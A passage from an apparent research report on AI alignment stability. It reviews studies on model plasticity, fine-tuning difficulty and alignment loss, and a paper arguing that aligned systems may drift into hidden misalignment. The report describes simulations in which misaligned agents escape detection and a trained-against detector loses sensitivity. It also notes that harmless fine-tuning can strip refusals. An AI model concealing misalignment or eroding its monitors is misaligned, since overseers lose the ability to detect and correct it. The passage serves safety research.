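A direct test would take models that differ only in how easily they adapt, give them all the same values, and measure how well each model keeps those values through further training. No experiment of this kind seems to have been published. The closest is in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, where Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, varying only the weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at every step. They then fine-tuned the models and measured how well they learned. They call this plasticity, and it is close to learnability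 in this report's sense.

Models trained with more weight decay than the usual 0.1 were more plastic. The best value was 1.0 for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 for a model trained on 140. In some cases, a model that was slightly worse than another after pretraining was better after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues also measured stability, which is how much the models kept of their earlier performance on five tests of language and common sense after learning something new. More plastic models were sometimes less stable.

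This supports a link between learning easily and changing easily, but only for skills. One of the study's fine-tuning tasks included up to 2,000 safety examples among 20,000 ordinary instructions, but it measured how well models learned to be safe, not whether they stayed safe. Measuring safety and stances before and after another round of fine-tuning on unrelated tasks would test whether the link also holds for values.

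A model can be harder to teach without being more stable. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that after instruction tuning, a version of OLMo-1B pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard tests than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had done better before tuning. In smaller models, adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights did more damage the longer pretraining had lasted. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate showed the same pattern. The researchers did not see the drop in final performance in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

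Longer pretraining made some models both harder to teach and easier to damage. In the TinyLlama result of Ji and colleagues, models with more pretraining also lost their alignment faster. Learnability and instability therefore do not always rise together, since the models that were harder to fine-tune did not keep more of what they knew. Learnability and stability seem to depend on several features of a network, some of which raise one and lower the other, while others lower both.

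### Does random drift lead to misalignment?

Even if learnability doesn't cause drift, repeated changes to a model might. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine the hypothesis that an aligned system will usually become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed and imperfect tests. They compare alignment to the heat in a warm pot because both are special arrangements that random change tends to destroy.

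Clymer and colleagues also give a reply, that misalignment which escapes detection is a special arrangement too. The hypothesis therefore depends on an asymmetry between alignment and hidden misalignment. One candidate is that many more goals are compatible with hidden misalignment than with alignment. This could produce drift only if small changes to the network could turn one kind of goal into the other without lowering the network's score, and if long training favoured whichever kind takes up more of the space of possible networks. They know of no tests of these claims.

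Their simulation of 10,000 agents shows how selection can slow drift. Each agent has its own chance of becoming misaligned at each step. Developers remove the misaligned agents they can detect and replace them with aligned ones that take their traits from the current population. Agents that drift quickly soon disappear, so the remaining ones drift more and more slowly. If the agents' chances of drifting are at first spread evenly between 0 and 1, those that are still aligned after t steps have an average chance of

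$$\frac{1}{t+2}$$

The drift between steps 100 and 1,000 is then about as large as the drift between steps 10 and 100. Selection never stops the drift completely, and misaligned agents that escape detection accumulate. How serious the problem becomes depends on how many of the original agents were very stable.

A second simulation uses gradient descent and includes a detector that training can affect. Whenever the detector reports misalignment, the update makes the model slightly more aligned but the detector slightly less sensitive. Small random pushes towards misalignment can then build up undetected. This is a reason to keep some tests out of training.

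The evidence from language models gives this hypothesis limited support. Harmless fine-tuning can remove refusals, and self-training can gradually weaken them, as the hypothesis predicts. But most measured changes were towards something identifiable, such as the opinions in a dataset, the behaviour of the pretrained model or a familiar type of bad character. Clymer and colleagues themselves think the hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents. They point to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose reasoning appears mostly benign even though its developer didn't train it to be harmless or honest. They think the hypothesis may fit future systems better, because these may hide misalignment more skilfully and accumulate much longer memories.

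Researchers could separate these explanations by training many copies of one aligned model on different harmless tasks, with no KL penalty. If pretraining pulls models back, the copies' values should all move towards those of the pretrained model. If the drift is random, their values should move apart. If hidden misalignment is more common among possible networks, most copies should eventually develop it.
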